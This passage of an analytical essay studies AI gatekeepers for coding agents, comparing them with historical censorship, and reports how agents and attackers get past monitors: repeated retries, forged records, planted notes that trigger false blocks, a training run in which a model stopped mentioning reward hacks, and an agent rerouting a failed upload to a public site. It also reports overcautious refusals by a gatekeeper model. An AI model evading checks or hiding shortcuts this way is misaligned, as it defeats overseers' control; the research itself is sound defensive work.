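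Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions to the gatekeepers without running them, changing one condition at a time. Using a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code it cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests it received. Claude Code fails closed, so it counted each missing verdict as a refusal. Among 224 acceptable actions from a separate set of tasks, mistaken refusals rose from 23 to 134, which the miss rate alone doesn't show.

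More information about the targets didn't reduce misses either. In a common test with ten model settings, the overall miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when each target's current owner and status were also added. Information that a file belongs to a colleague gives a gatekeeper no reason to refuse unless the gatekeeper also has a rule that colleagues' files are off limits.

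A sentence stating the scope did help, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user Alex and to one named component. The table shows the verdicts on the same recorded actions with and without such a sentence.

| Gatekeeper in | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
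|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas here both fell. The models could apply the standard reasonably well once someone told them what it was.

Tool outputs also became useful once the gatekeepers were told the scope. In the common test, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut it to 2%. Most of the second drop came from commands that cancel a job by its number. The number doesn't show whose job it is, so even gatekeepers that had been told the scope missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the earlier output, compared with 4% with that output. Anthropic hides tool results from auto mode's classifier to protect it from planted instructions, but this also withholds information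 that helps catch such cancellations.

Codex made a different kind of mistake. Its gatekeeper rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the user had stated the scope, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. That policy may be defensible, but it departs from the scope the user had stated.

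The added sentence helped the agents themselves even more. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks from the start with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the right final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Much of the gatekeepers' apparent weakness came from instructions that left out the scope, and the same omission had caused errors by the agents.

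### Why these rates are so much worse than the developers'

AmPermBench's miss rates are several times the developers' own (17% for auto mode and 9.7% for Auto-review on overeager actions), mainly because the cases differ. AmPermBench deliberately leaves the scope vague and counts an action as out of scope if it breaks a rule in the reference answer, even if the gatekeeper had no way to know the rule. A careful human reviewer with the same request would have missed many of these cases. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were real incidents that somebody had recognised as overstepping, so the violations were presumably easier to see.

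The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from 10,000 ordinary calls, most of them not close to anything forbidden, while the benchmark's acceptable actions all change something and closely resemble the forbidden ones.

The benchmark counts are also small. Claude Code's gatekeeper judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, or 54%, 42% and 67%. With that much variation between runs, the fall from Ji and colleagues' 70.3% to 54% is weak evidence of progress.

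The developers' rates are the better guide if users mostly name what they want changed, but the benchmark's rates may be better if users mostly hand over loosely described jobs. Nobody has published how often real requests leave out a rule that matters. A developer could estimate this by showing users a sample of approved actions and asking whether they had meant to allow them.

### Keeping a standard up to date

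One remedy is to have the gatekeeper read its policy each time it makes a judgment. Older safety classifiers learned a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy required new labels and retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models released in October 2025, reads whatever policy a developer writes and applies it to the content. Auto mode's classifier also works from prose rules. Such a gatekeeper can't repeat Anfossi's mistake of enforcing a ban his superiors had dropped 62 years earlier, because it has only the current rules. OpenAI conceded that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate, and that reading and reasoning take more time and computation.

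The experiment with scope statements is good evidence that written rules can work, but Yang and colleagues took each statement from the answer key, so they tested only complete and correct ones. A real user has to think of the rule before the agent breaks it. Some models also apply rules badly. In the common test, GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 38% of acceptable actions with the rules stated and 37% without them.

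The gatekeeper could ask the user when the scope is unclear. One question at the start ("only your own files, or the whole team's?") would settle whether many later actions are allowed, and a user is more likely to read it than the fiftieth permission prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend asking such questions but didn't measure how often an agent would need to.

Even when a policy can be changed, somebody has to decide to change it, and an expiry date can force that decision. England's Licensing Act of 1662 ran for limited terms, so its supporters had to win a new vote to keep it, and in 1695 they couldn't. The decree of 1616 had no such limit, so its opponents had to persuade Rome to act. Each of a gatekeeper model's rules could carry a date by which somebody must test it again on recent work. However, renewal can become a formality, and expiry is dangerous for rules against rare disasters,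 because they look unnecessary while they are working. Such a rule should stay in force until its review is complete, even if the review is late.

Neither remedy supplies the missing evidence about refused work. An operator can get it by approving a small random sample of borderline refusals and recording what happens. In the earlier example, the command used to be harmful 20% of the time and H was nine times B. If the operator approves 30 such commands and none does harm, the true rate is probably below the 10% threshold, because at a rate of 10% or more, 30 harmless approvals in a row would happen at most about 4% of the time. If the old estimate was still right, each approval loses an average of 0.2 × 9B − 0.8 × B = B, so the trial loses about 30B. If the rate has fallen to 2%, each approval gains an average of 0.8B, so lifting the refusal gains 800B a month for a command that agents propose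 1,000 times a month.

Random approval is not worth the risk when H is enormous, as it is for deleting a production database. In such cases the operator can run the command on a copy, or ask the user afterwards whether the refusal was right, which gives weaker evidence but risks nothing. Random approval also needs protection against repeated attempts. If the gatekeeper approves 1% of refused actions at random, an agent that tries the same action 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator should therefore make the random choice once per task and apply the result to every repeated attempt.

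## Incentives to go around the gatekeeper

An agent that repeats a refused action until it gets through has circumvented its gatekeeper, even if the gatekeeper examined every attempt. Authors who printed abroad and programmers who switch off their checks use different methods, but their incentive is similar, because avoiding the gatekeeper is easier than submitting to it.

### When going around pays

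Submitting a proposal costs the proposer some waiting, w. With probability r the gatekeeper refuses it, and he also loses V, what the proposal was worth to him. Going around costs D for the detour itself, plus a penalty F if the authorities catch him, which they do with probability q. He does better to go around when

w + rV > D + qF.

Suppose a publisher expects to earn £100 from each book. Waiting for a licence costs him £5. Printing abroad without one costs an extra £20 and carries a 10% chance of a £300 fine, for an average cost of £50. If the licenser refuses 10% of ordinary books and 90% of libels, applying costs him an average of £15 for an ordinary book and £95 for a libel, so he applies for licences for ordinary books and prints libels abroad.

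The proposals most likely to be refused are the first to bypass the gatekeeper, and if the gatekeeper is any good, those are mostly the harmful ones. Making the gatekeeper stricter then starts to drive the others away too. If the licenser began refusing half of all ordinary books, applying would cost £55 and the publisher would print those abroad too. His regular orders would also keep foreign printers and smugglers in business, making it cheaper to print the next libel abroad and smuggle it in.

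Strictness can therefore backfire even when nobody can turn the gatekeeper off. In the table, a strict gatekeeper misses 5% of the harmful proposals it receives, but 30% of harmful proposals go around it. A lenient one misses 15% of those it receives, but only 5% go around it.

| Of 2,000 harmful proposals | Strict gatekeeper | Lenient gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Go around | 600 | 100 |
| Reach the gatekeeper | 1,400 | 1,900 |
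| Wrongly approved | 70 | 285 |
| Take effect in total | 670 (33.5%) | 385 (about 19%) |

If a is the share of harmful proposals that go around the gatekeeper and m is its miss rate, the share that takes effect is a + (1 − a)m. The strict gatekeeper would still be better if it drove away less than 15% of harmful proposals. But an operator who looks only at the gatekeepers' decisions will count 70 mistakes for the strict one against 285 for the other and conclude that strictness is working. To find a, someone has to look for proposals that never reached the gatekeeper.

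The example also assumes that nothing else stops a proposal that goes around the gatekeeper. If other controls stop a share s of these proposals, the total becomes a(1 − s) + (1 − a)m, and the strict gatekeeper does better once s exceeds 57%. A sandbox that closes most of an agent's other routes may well stop that many, though the English searchers who broke down printers' doors probably did not.

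### Another approver, another place, another label, another try

A proposer can choose another approver who may be more lenient. French royal censorship in the eighteenth century openly allowed this. *La Censure Royale à la fin du dix-huitième siècle* (Cerf, 1967), a study of 359 surviving censors' reports, explains that an author could ask for a different censor after a refusal. The office then had both reports and could compare them, so the second opinion did not hide the first. Choosing another approver becomes circumvention when the second approver doesn't know about the first refusal.

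Proposers can avoid the gatekeeper by moving outside its jurisdiction. The gatekeeper's standard doesn't apply to a book or command that never reaches it, so changing the standard can affect these cases only by changing how many proposers want to leave.

Relabelling a work keeps the same approver but misleads him about what he is judging. Around the same time, a French author submitted an *Apology for the Bad Soils of France*. The title sounded agricultural, so a clerk sent it to Guettard, a geologist who censored scientific books. Guettard found that it fiercely attacked the royal finances and the clergy. He reported that the first part seemed to be there only to get the second past an inattentive reader, and recommended allowing only the first. The trick failed because he read to the end, as the censors Cerf studied generally did.

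Retrying means going back to the same approver with the same aim. It is often legitimate, as when an author makes the cuts a censor asked for. It becomes circumvention when all the proposer gains is another chance at a mistaken approval.

### Galileo's two approvals

Galileo's *Dialogue* appeared in 1632 with the approval of two gatekeepers, and the Inquisition convicted him the following year. His case shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone has complied with a gatekeeper or gone around it.

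Niccolò Riccardi was then Master of the Sacred Palace, the office that Anfossi held two centuries later. According to Museo Galileo's *The beginning of a new age (1632)*, he read the manuscript in 1630, raised no objections and approved it for printing in Rome. But Galileo's Roman patron, Federico Cesi, died that summer, and plague made it hard to send anything between Rome and Florence, where Galileo lived, so Galileo decided to print it there instead.

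This brought in a second approver, the inquisitor of Florence. The process there went fairly quickly, but Riccardi still had to agree. He asked to see only the preface and the ending again, and then delayed. When the Tuscan ambassador pressed him, Riccardi authorised the printing but demanded a written release from all responsibility. He also sent the inquisitor Pope Urban VIII's conditions. The book had to present the earth's motion as a hypothesis and include the Pope's own argument, that God's power is beyond human reasoning about causes. It could not mention the tides in its title or main argument, because Galileo considered them physical evidence that the earth moves.

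Galileo obeyed most carefully in the parts of the book that Riccardi had looked at. The preface praised the decree of 1616 and described the Copernican side as "a pure mathematical hypothesis", and the title did not mention the tides. But the last part of the book explained his theory of the tides at length, and Galileo gave the Pope's argument to Simplicio, the character who is wrong about nearly everything else.

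Urban was furious, and that summer a commission examined the book. Its members were the Pope's theologian Agostino Oreggi, the Jesuit Melchior Inchofer and Riccardi himself, whom Museo Galileo's *Irate theologians (1632-1633)* calls "both judge and judged". According to Anatrini's *The Theologian's Endgame* (2020), Riccardi and Oreggi wrote the report, which refers to Riccardi in the third person. Its first charge was that Galileo had printed Rome's imprimatur without authorisation and without telling the man who had signed it.

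That charge cleared Riccardi. It had some basis, because his approval of 1630 was for a Rome edition. But he had also authorised the Florence printing, and because he sat on the commission, it was poorly placed to judge how much that mattered. Each approver had been able to rely on the other. The Florentine inquisitor had Riccardi's letter, and Riccardi had his written release and an inquisitor in Florence to apply the conditions.

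In 2020 Anatrini found another censor's report in the State Archive of Rome, probably by Oreggi and from early 1633. It contains two incompatible verdicts, perhaps so that the Pope could choose. One would have allowed the book to be republished after corrections, with a harsh warning to the author. The other held that the licence had never been valid. In 1616 the Inquisition had ordered Galileo personally not to teach or defend the earth's motion, and he had not mentioned this when he applied.

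Cancelling an approval that somebody obtained by hiding a relevant fact is reasonable, since otherwise concealment would carry no risk. But it also makes approval less valuable. An author who can be put on trial despite having a licence has more reason to go around the gatekeeper next time. Galileo published his last major book in 1638 in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power.

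### Foreign presses and tacit permissions

French authors followed the same route for the next century and a half. In a letter of 20 June 1733, quoted in The Marginalian (2013), Voltaire complained that Dutch publishers made a million francs a year "because Frenchmen have brains", and begged an official not to clip writers' wings so closely. A year later the hangman publicly burnt his *English Letters*, which made the book famous.

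Cerf quotes a 1773 letter to the King of Prussia in which the philosopher d'Alembert described this incentive. Many authors, he wrote, would have let the censors geld them by half for the sake of peace. When they saw that the censors wanted to geld them completely, they removed nothing and sent their work to Marc-Michel Rey in Amsterdam or Gabriel Cramer, Voltaire's printer in Geneva. D'Alembert was not neutral, but if he was right, strict censors failed to get even the cuts that authors would have accepted from milder ones.

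Censors had their own reasons to be strict. In July 1758 *De l'esprit*, by the philosopher Helvétius, went on sale with full royal approval. Within two weeks the king's council had stopped the sale, and the Paris law court later ordered the book burnt. Helvétius lost his post at court. Tercier, who had approved the book as its censor, lost that post and a senior job at the foreign ministry. According to Cerf, royal censors who were too lax risked having the Church and the courts condemn what they had approved, while those who were too severe risked driving the trade to the illegal channel.

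Malesherbes, who directed the royal book office from about 1750 to 1763, thought the remedy was tolerance, because the book trade had grown too large and readers too eager for force to work. He relied heavily on the tacit permission, which Rideau (2008), in *Commentary on Diderot's Letter on the book trade (1763)*, traces to a royal register of 1714. The register marked some books as suitable for a tacit permission but not for a privilege, the normal form of approval. Unlike a privilege, a tacit permission carried no royal seal, gave the bookseller no exclusive right and did not put the censor's name in print. The title page often gave a foreign place of publication, so that the government could pretend it had never allowed the printing.

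The tacit permission reduced the incentive to print abroad. It gave the bookseller a cheaper and safer option at home, and approving a book was less risky for the censor because the public never learned his name. The office also kept some influence over the text. One author, who wrote about the American Revolution with too much sympathy, agreed to many changes while seeking a privilege. The censor still refused the privilege and wondered whether even a tacit permission would be too generous. If the author had gone straight to Amsterdam, the censor could not have asked for any changes.

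Still riskier books could receive a "simple tolerance", an unrecorded promise that the police would ignore them. According to Malesherbes, officials told the bookseller to be ready to make the edition disappear and promised to warn him before any search. Some booksellers got into trouble because they wrongly assumed they had this protection. By the 1770s and 1780s, tacit permissions had become almost as official as privileges. Censors grew wary of granting them and recommended simple tolerances instead, apparently because an informal exception was useful only while nobody could hold the approver to it.

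Nobody knows how many books these permissions kept in France. Diderot wrote in 1763 that any banned work became as common as a licensed one within four months, which suggests that many banned books still circulated. He was writing for the Paris booksellers, though, who were losing sales to foreign printers and wanted the rules relaxed.

Seaward (2013) argues that French censorship could also be remarkably successful abroad between 1770 and 1789, because French officials worked with foreign ones and concentrated on a few targets, such as libels and news about affairs of state. This fits with the previous finding, because a government that tolerates most of what it dislikes has more officials and diplomatic favours left to use against the books it fears most. It can then raise q, the chance of getting caught, for those books.

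### Users who turn the checks off

A programmer who turns off a coding agent's permission prompts is removing his own check, since he is the approver, and he breaks no law and usually no rule. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Counting people who had ever skipped the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the share was 62%.

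Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behaviour at OpenAI before Auto-review. Frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox and no approvals, and a sizable minority inside the company let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. Others kept the approval prompts but approved commands they did not fully understand, partly from fatigue.

These choices can be sensible for the user and still bad overall. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. At $60 an hour, that costs him about $17 a day. Suppose careful checking would prevent an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day that would cost him $50,000, or $5 a day on average. He saves $12 a day by turning the prompts off. If the accident would also cost his customers $450,000, the total expected loss is $50 a day, so the prompts are worth keeping overall,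 even though he still saves money by turning them off.

A gatekeeper model changes the choice by lowering w, the cost of waiting. If waiting costs this programmer $2 a day instead of $17, he will keep the gatekeeper on even if he considers only his own interests. Auto mode and Auto-review resemble the tacit permission in this respect, since both companies were trying to win back users who had already left. Gusto, for instance, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely.

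There is some evidence that this works. By late April 2026, about a week after the release of Auto-review, most of the tokens (units of text) that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app came from sessions in that mode, and the share was growing. But Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of those staff had switched from Full Access and how many from manual approval. Only those who switched from Full Access gained a check, since the others already had one and replaced it. Anthropic's figures come from before it made auto mode the default, so they can't show whether the 25% has fallen.

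The share of sessions run with the checks off matters at least as much as the miss rate. Suppose a quarter of harmful actions occur in such sessions, and the gatekeeper misses 17% of the rest. Then 38% of harmful actions take effect. Halving the miss rate would reduce this to 31%, but halving the share of unchecked sessions would reduce it to 27%. The one-quarter figure may be too high, because some people who skip the prompts probably work on disposable machines where an agent can do little damage. It could also be too low if the users who skip the prompts also take the most risks in other ways.

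### Agents that try again

Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent may look for another route after a refusal, even without any hostile aim. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, though no gatekeeper had blocked it, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do. Publishing the report there would have achieved roughly what the user wanted, but strangers could have read it.

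When the obstacle is a gatekeeper model, another attempt also gives the gatekeeper another chance to make a mistake. If it misses a harmful action with probability m, and each verdict is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

| Miss rate on one attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 31% | 43% | 84% |
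| 5% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% |

Auto mode's original miss rate of 17% would thus become 43% over three attempts. This is a good reason to limit repeated denials, as both products do. Trębacz and colleagues have a related reason. They watch for cases in which Codex tries to game the reviewer, and they stop a session after repeated denials to make this less likely. With a limit of three denials in a row, the miss rate would still be 43%. A limit of two would lower it to 31% but would also interrupt more agents that had done nothing wrong.

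A classifier that wrongly refuses an action because it lacks some information will usually refuse it again for the same reason, so repeated refusals are weaker evidence of harm than they would be if verdicts were independent. With independent verdicts, 1 harmful action in 1,000, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate, two refusals in a row for the same aim would mean a 98% chance that the aim was harmful.

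If misses cluster in the same way, retrying gains less than the formula suggests. Suppose the gatekeeper always approves 10% of harmful actions and has a 7.8% chance of approving each attempt at the others. Its miss rate on a single attempt is still 17%, but three attempts succeed only 29% of the time, compared with the formula's 43%. An agent that learns from each refusal could succeed more than 43% of the time. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how much the miss rate for single actions understates the risk from a persistent agent. A developer can measure the real figure by letting agents continue after refusals in a test environment and counting how many harmful aims they eventually achieve.

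### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

A training result from Google suggests that punishing an agent for going around a check, to raise its expected penalty qF, can go wrong if the penalty depends on what the agent writes about its action. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good grade without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

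The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who monitored only that reasoning would have thought hacking was declining. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

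In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because models often find more shortcuts as training continues, and the published comparison covers only how often the model mentioned them.

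Training reinforces whatever gets a better grade, and a shortcut got a better grade without a comment than with one, so the model could have learned to leave the comment out without intending to hide anything. The ban on Copernicanism created a similar incentive for astronomers, who could keep teaching the theory if they wrote "supposing" before it. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

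That run had no gatekeeper, but the same thing could happen if a developer trained an agent to avoid its gatekeeper's refusals. The agent might learn to propose fewer harmful actions, or it might learn to describe them in ways that win approval. Better descriptions alone would not help the agent with auto mode, because its classifier does not receive them, but they might affect Auto-review's decisions, so training against those decisions is riskier. A falling refusal rate would not show which behavior the agent had learned, so the developer would have to check what the approved actions did.

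## Several gatekeepers instead of one

Adding a second gatekeeper can make a system stricter or more lenient, depending on how the operator combines the two verdicts. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every approver agrees, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

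### All must agree, or any one may approve

Suppose a gatekeeper approves a good proposal with probability g and a bad one with probability b, its miss rate. If n identical gatekeepers err independently and all must approve, they pass a share gⁿ of good proposals and bⁿ of bad ones. If one approval is enough, the shares are 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ and 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the cases in between, where at least k of the n members must approve. The share approved is then

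Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where p is g or b and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The table applies these formulas to a gatekeeper that passes 99% of good proposals and 17% of bad ones, the second figure being auto mode's original miss rate.

| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 99% | 17% |
| Two, both must approve | 98% | 2.9% |
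| Two, either may approve | 99.99% | 31% |
| Three, at least two must approve | 99.97% | 7.7% |

The two stages of Anthropic's auto mode classifier form a polyarchy, because a command runs if either stage allows it. The second stage therefore lowered the false-block rate and raised the miss rate.

The better pair depends on H, the loss from a wrong approval, and B, the loss from a wrong refusal. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, requiring both approvals gives the lower expected loss when H is more than about 70 times B. Below that ratio, accepting either approval does. A single gatekeeper is never the best of the three options, but only because this calculation ignores the resources that reviews use.

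With free, independent reviews, an organisation could add members until it made practically no mistakes, so Sah and Stiglitz make the cost of reviewing central. In a hierarchy, the second gatekeeper reads only what the first has approved, which includes nearly every good proposal, so a good proposal needs 1.99 reviews on average. It needs 1.01 in a polyarchy and always three in the committee of three. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of levels in a hierarchy falls as reviews become more expensive and as the share of good proposals rises. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, which favours few levels unless the rare harm is very large.

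### When the gatekeepers make the same mistakes

Real gatekeepers do not err independently. The formula for errors that a gatekeeper shares with its proposer also applies to two gatekeepers. If they have the same miss rate and their misses have correlation ρ, both approve a harmful proposal with probability

b² + ρb(1 − b).

At ρ = 1 this is b, so the second gatekeeper catches nothing that the first missed. At ρ = 0.5 and b = 17%, it is about 10%, more than three times the 2.9% in the table.

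Correlations of this size are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By a standard formula, n judges with average correlation ρ are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges, which here is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average.

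The best single judge in Kohli's experiments did about as well as the whole panel or better. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to judge labels for online shopping, found that a panel equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes still beat each of its members. A panel can therefore help even when its judges are much less independent than its size suggests. Using different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors, and that its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

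Running the same model several times is cheaper, and it works to the extent that the model's verdicts vary randomly between runs. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had identical checkers vote on each answer and generated a new one whenever too few approved. In one test, a user tried to extract a password from a customer service bot that had to keep it secret. Without checkers, the bot revealed the password in 22% of its answers (11 of 50). With six checkers and four approvals required, 3.2% of the accepted answers were still unsafe.

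If every bad answer had the same chance of approval, the figure should have been 2.2%. But some bad answers get approval from nearly every copy of the checker, and those are the ones that get through. These answers matter far more when an operator aims for extreme safety. Watts and Sokol calculated that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as unchecked answers if all bad answers had equal chances, and 160 times as much after allowing for the ones that nearly every copy approves. Even the higher figure assumes that no bad answer is more likely to be approved than every good one, which nobody can guarantee.

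### Twelve reviewers and three records

These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, whereas Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured which models fail together under attack and gave the models different evidence to read.

The task was approving payments. An agent proposed to pay a supplier, and the user's request named the supplier but not the account or the amount. Three records contained those details: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system and the supplier's web portal. Each reviewer read one record, along with the request, the proposed payment and a justification written by the agent. There were twelve reviewers, one for each pairing of a record with one of four small models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google.

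The attacker tried to get either a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked. It could forge the details in a record, or plant a note in a record or in the justification, which all twelve reviewers read. Another small model repeatedly rewrote many of the notes and kept the versions that worked best. An attack counted as fooling a reviewer if the reviewer gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

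A pilot tested the theory that the groups of reviewers that wrongly approve are also the ones that wrongly block. The results did not fit the theory, because the two kinds of groups looked quite different. Zanolini then wrote down new predictions, with pass marks, and tested them on new payments and new notes.

Forged records got frauds past the reviewers. A forged invoice reliably fooled all four reviewers that read the invoice and none of the other eight, and the other two records gave the same pattern. Notes in the justification almost never got a fraud approved. The best of them made its target approve 8.3% of the frauds during the rewriting. A reviewer that compares account numbers can find a mismatch whatever the agent says about it, but there is no mismatch if the record itself shows the attacker's account.

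Part of this follows from the design, since a forged invoice could not fool a reviewer that never received it. The experiment also showed that using a different model family gave no protection against a forged record, and that the text all the reviewers read did not persuade them to approve fraud. The wording of the instructions probably helped them resist. In a trial without attacks, one model approved 6 of 20 obvious frauds until Zanolini told the reviewers to compare the payment field by field. He also cites work in which persuasive text led models that monitor coding agents to allow harmful actions, so the pattern may not hold where there are no fields to compare.

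Across all three records, notes in the justification led reviewers to block correct payments. The worst notes made 8 to 10 of the 12 reviewers do so. All 38 notes aimed at one or two model families made Mistral's model reject at least half of the correct payments, whichever family they targeted. Of those notes, 17 had the same effect on Alibaba's model, 9 on Meta's and none on Google's. When Zanolini hid the justification from a copy of the twelve reviewers, the notes had almost no effect. Getting a correct payment blocked was much easier than getting a fraud approved, probably because blocking takes only a suspicion, which a note can raise without contradicting any record.

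### Counting records instead of votes

A forged record can produce four wrong approvals, so a simple vote needs at least five approvals to be safe. But a good blocking note may leave a correct payment with only two to four approvals, and it is then refused. Zanolini instead proposes approving a payment if the approving reviewers have read at least two different records. A payment with four approvals from readers of the same invoice is then refused, and a correct payment can pass with only two approvals if those reviewers read different records.

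The table shows the results on attacks that had played no part in choosing the rules.

| Approve the payment if | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals cover at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Votes weighted by past accuracy reach a cut-off | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

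The weighted vote was the best of the counting rules, and the difference of 6.5 percentage points exceeded the threshold set in advance. Many of the correct payments were under attack, so 0.9% is not an estimate for normal office conditions. The advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when the rules were tested on notes aimed at a model family left out of the training data.

The rule lets fraud through if a forged invoice fools the reviewers who read it and one reviewer of another record makes an unrelated mistake. A stricter rule required that, for any one record, two approvals come from reviewers who hadn't read it. This removed these cases but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

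### The prediction that failed, and a reviewer nobody can persuade

Zanolini had also predicted that no blocking attack would leave approvals only from reviewers who read the same record, but one did. A note tuned against Google's model made ten of the twelve reviewers block correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make those same two reviewers approve a fraud. The verdicts would be the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the verdicts must either pay the fraud or block the correct payment. No rule for combining these twelve reviewers' verdicts can therefore withstand every attack in the study. Zanolini reports this as a negative result, as he had committed to do.

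The 0.9% is an average over attacks, but the failed prediction was about the worst attack. An attacker able to choose the most effective tested attack against each rule could block 10% of correct payments under the two-record rule, 60% under the weighted vote and all of them under a majority vote.

The plan had included a second pool with a thirteenth reviewer, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the accounting record. A note can't change the program's decision, but a forged accounting record can. Under the note that had defeated the twelve models, only the two invoice readers and the rule engine approved the payment. Together they covered two records, so the payment went through. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments in this pool. The best vote, in which the twelve persuadable models can outnumber the rule engine, blocked 5.8%.

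One rule engine is not enough to stop an attacker who forges one record and also persuades every model. Stopping that attacker takes three rule engines, each checking a separate, independent record, so that two still agree after the forgery. Zanolini concedes that this particular task would then need no models. But a rule engine can only compare fields, so a person or a model still has to read an invoice written as an e-mail, a contract clause, or a code change that must match a specification.

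Zanolini later tested stronger models, without pre-registration. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra erred only when their own record was forged, and Gemini 4 Argon made one mistake outside those cases. In an attempt to tailor notes to Opus, which used about $76 of computing, the notes written by DeepSeek-V3.2 changed none of 640 verdicts. The stronger models' size did not protect them, since the transferred notes made the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 block 45% of correct payments.

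When each strong model reads one of the three records, counting votes is the same as counting records. Requiring two approvals out of three produced no errors on the test attacks. Requiring all three blocked about 31% of correct payments, because a model that reads a forged record refuses. For strong models, the benefit therefore came from reading several records rather than from using several models.

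Even a model that resists persuasion can be too cautious. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a stray line that looked like a trace of tampering but gave no instructions. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon refused none. If a rule engine approves these payments from the accounting record, and two models that read the other records each refuse 30% independently, requiring two approvals passes 91% of the payments (1 − 0.3²), while requiring all three passes 49% (0.7²).

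This evidence all comes from one invented payment task and fairly low-effort attacks. Coding agents are a harder case because the only record of what the user authorised may be the user's own messages. A second model that reads the same messages will be missing the same facts. Giving the second reviewer a list of who owns which files, or the project's test results, would be more useful. Zanolini suggests code changes, checked against tests and a specification, as a good next experiment.

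### Fixed rules around a model

Gatekeeper products already combine fixed rules with a model. A deny rule works like another gatekeeper in a hierarchy, because an action must get past both the rule and the model, so a careless deny rule causes false blocks. An allow rule works like a gatekeeper in a polyarchy, because it lets an action through without the model. Careless allow rules therefore cause misses, which is why auto mode suspends the broadest ones.

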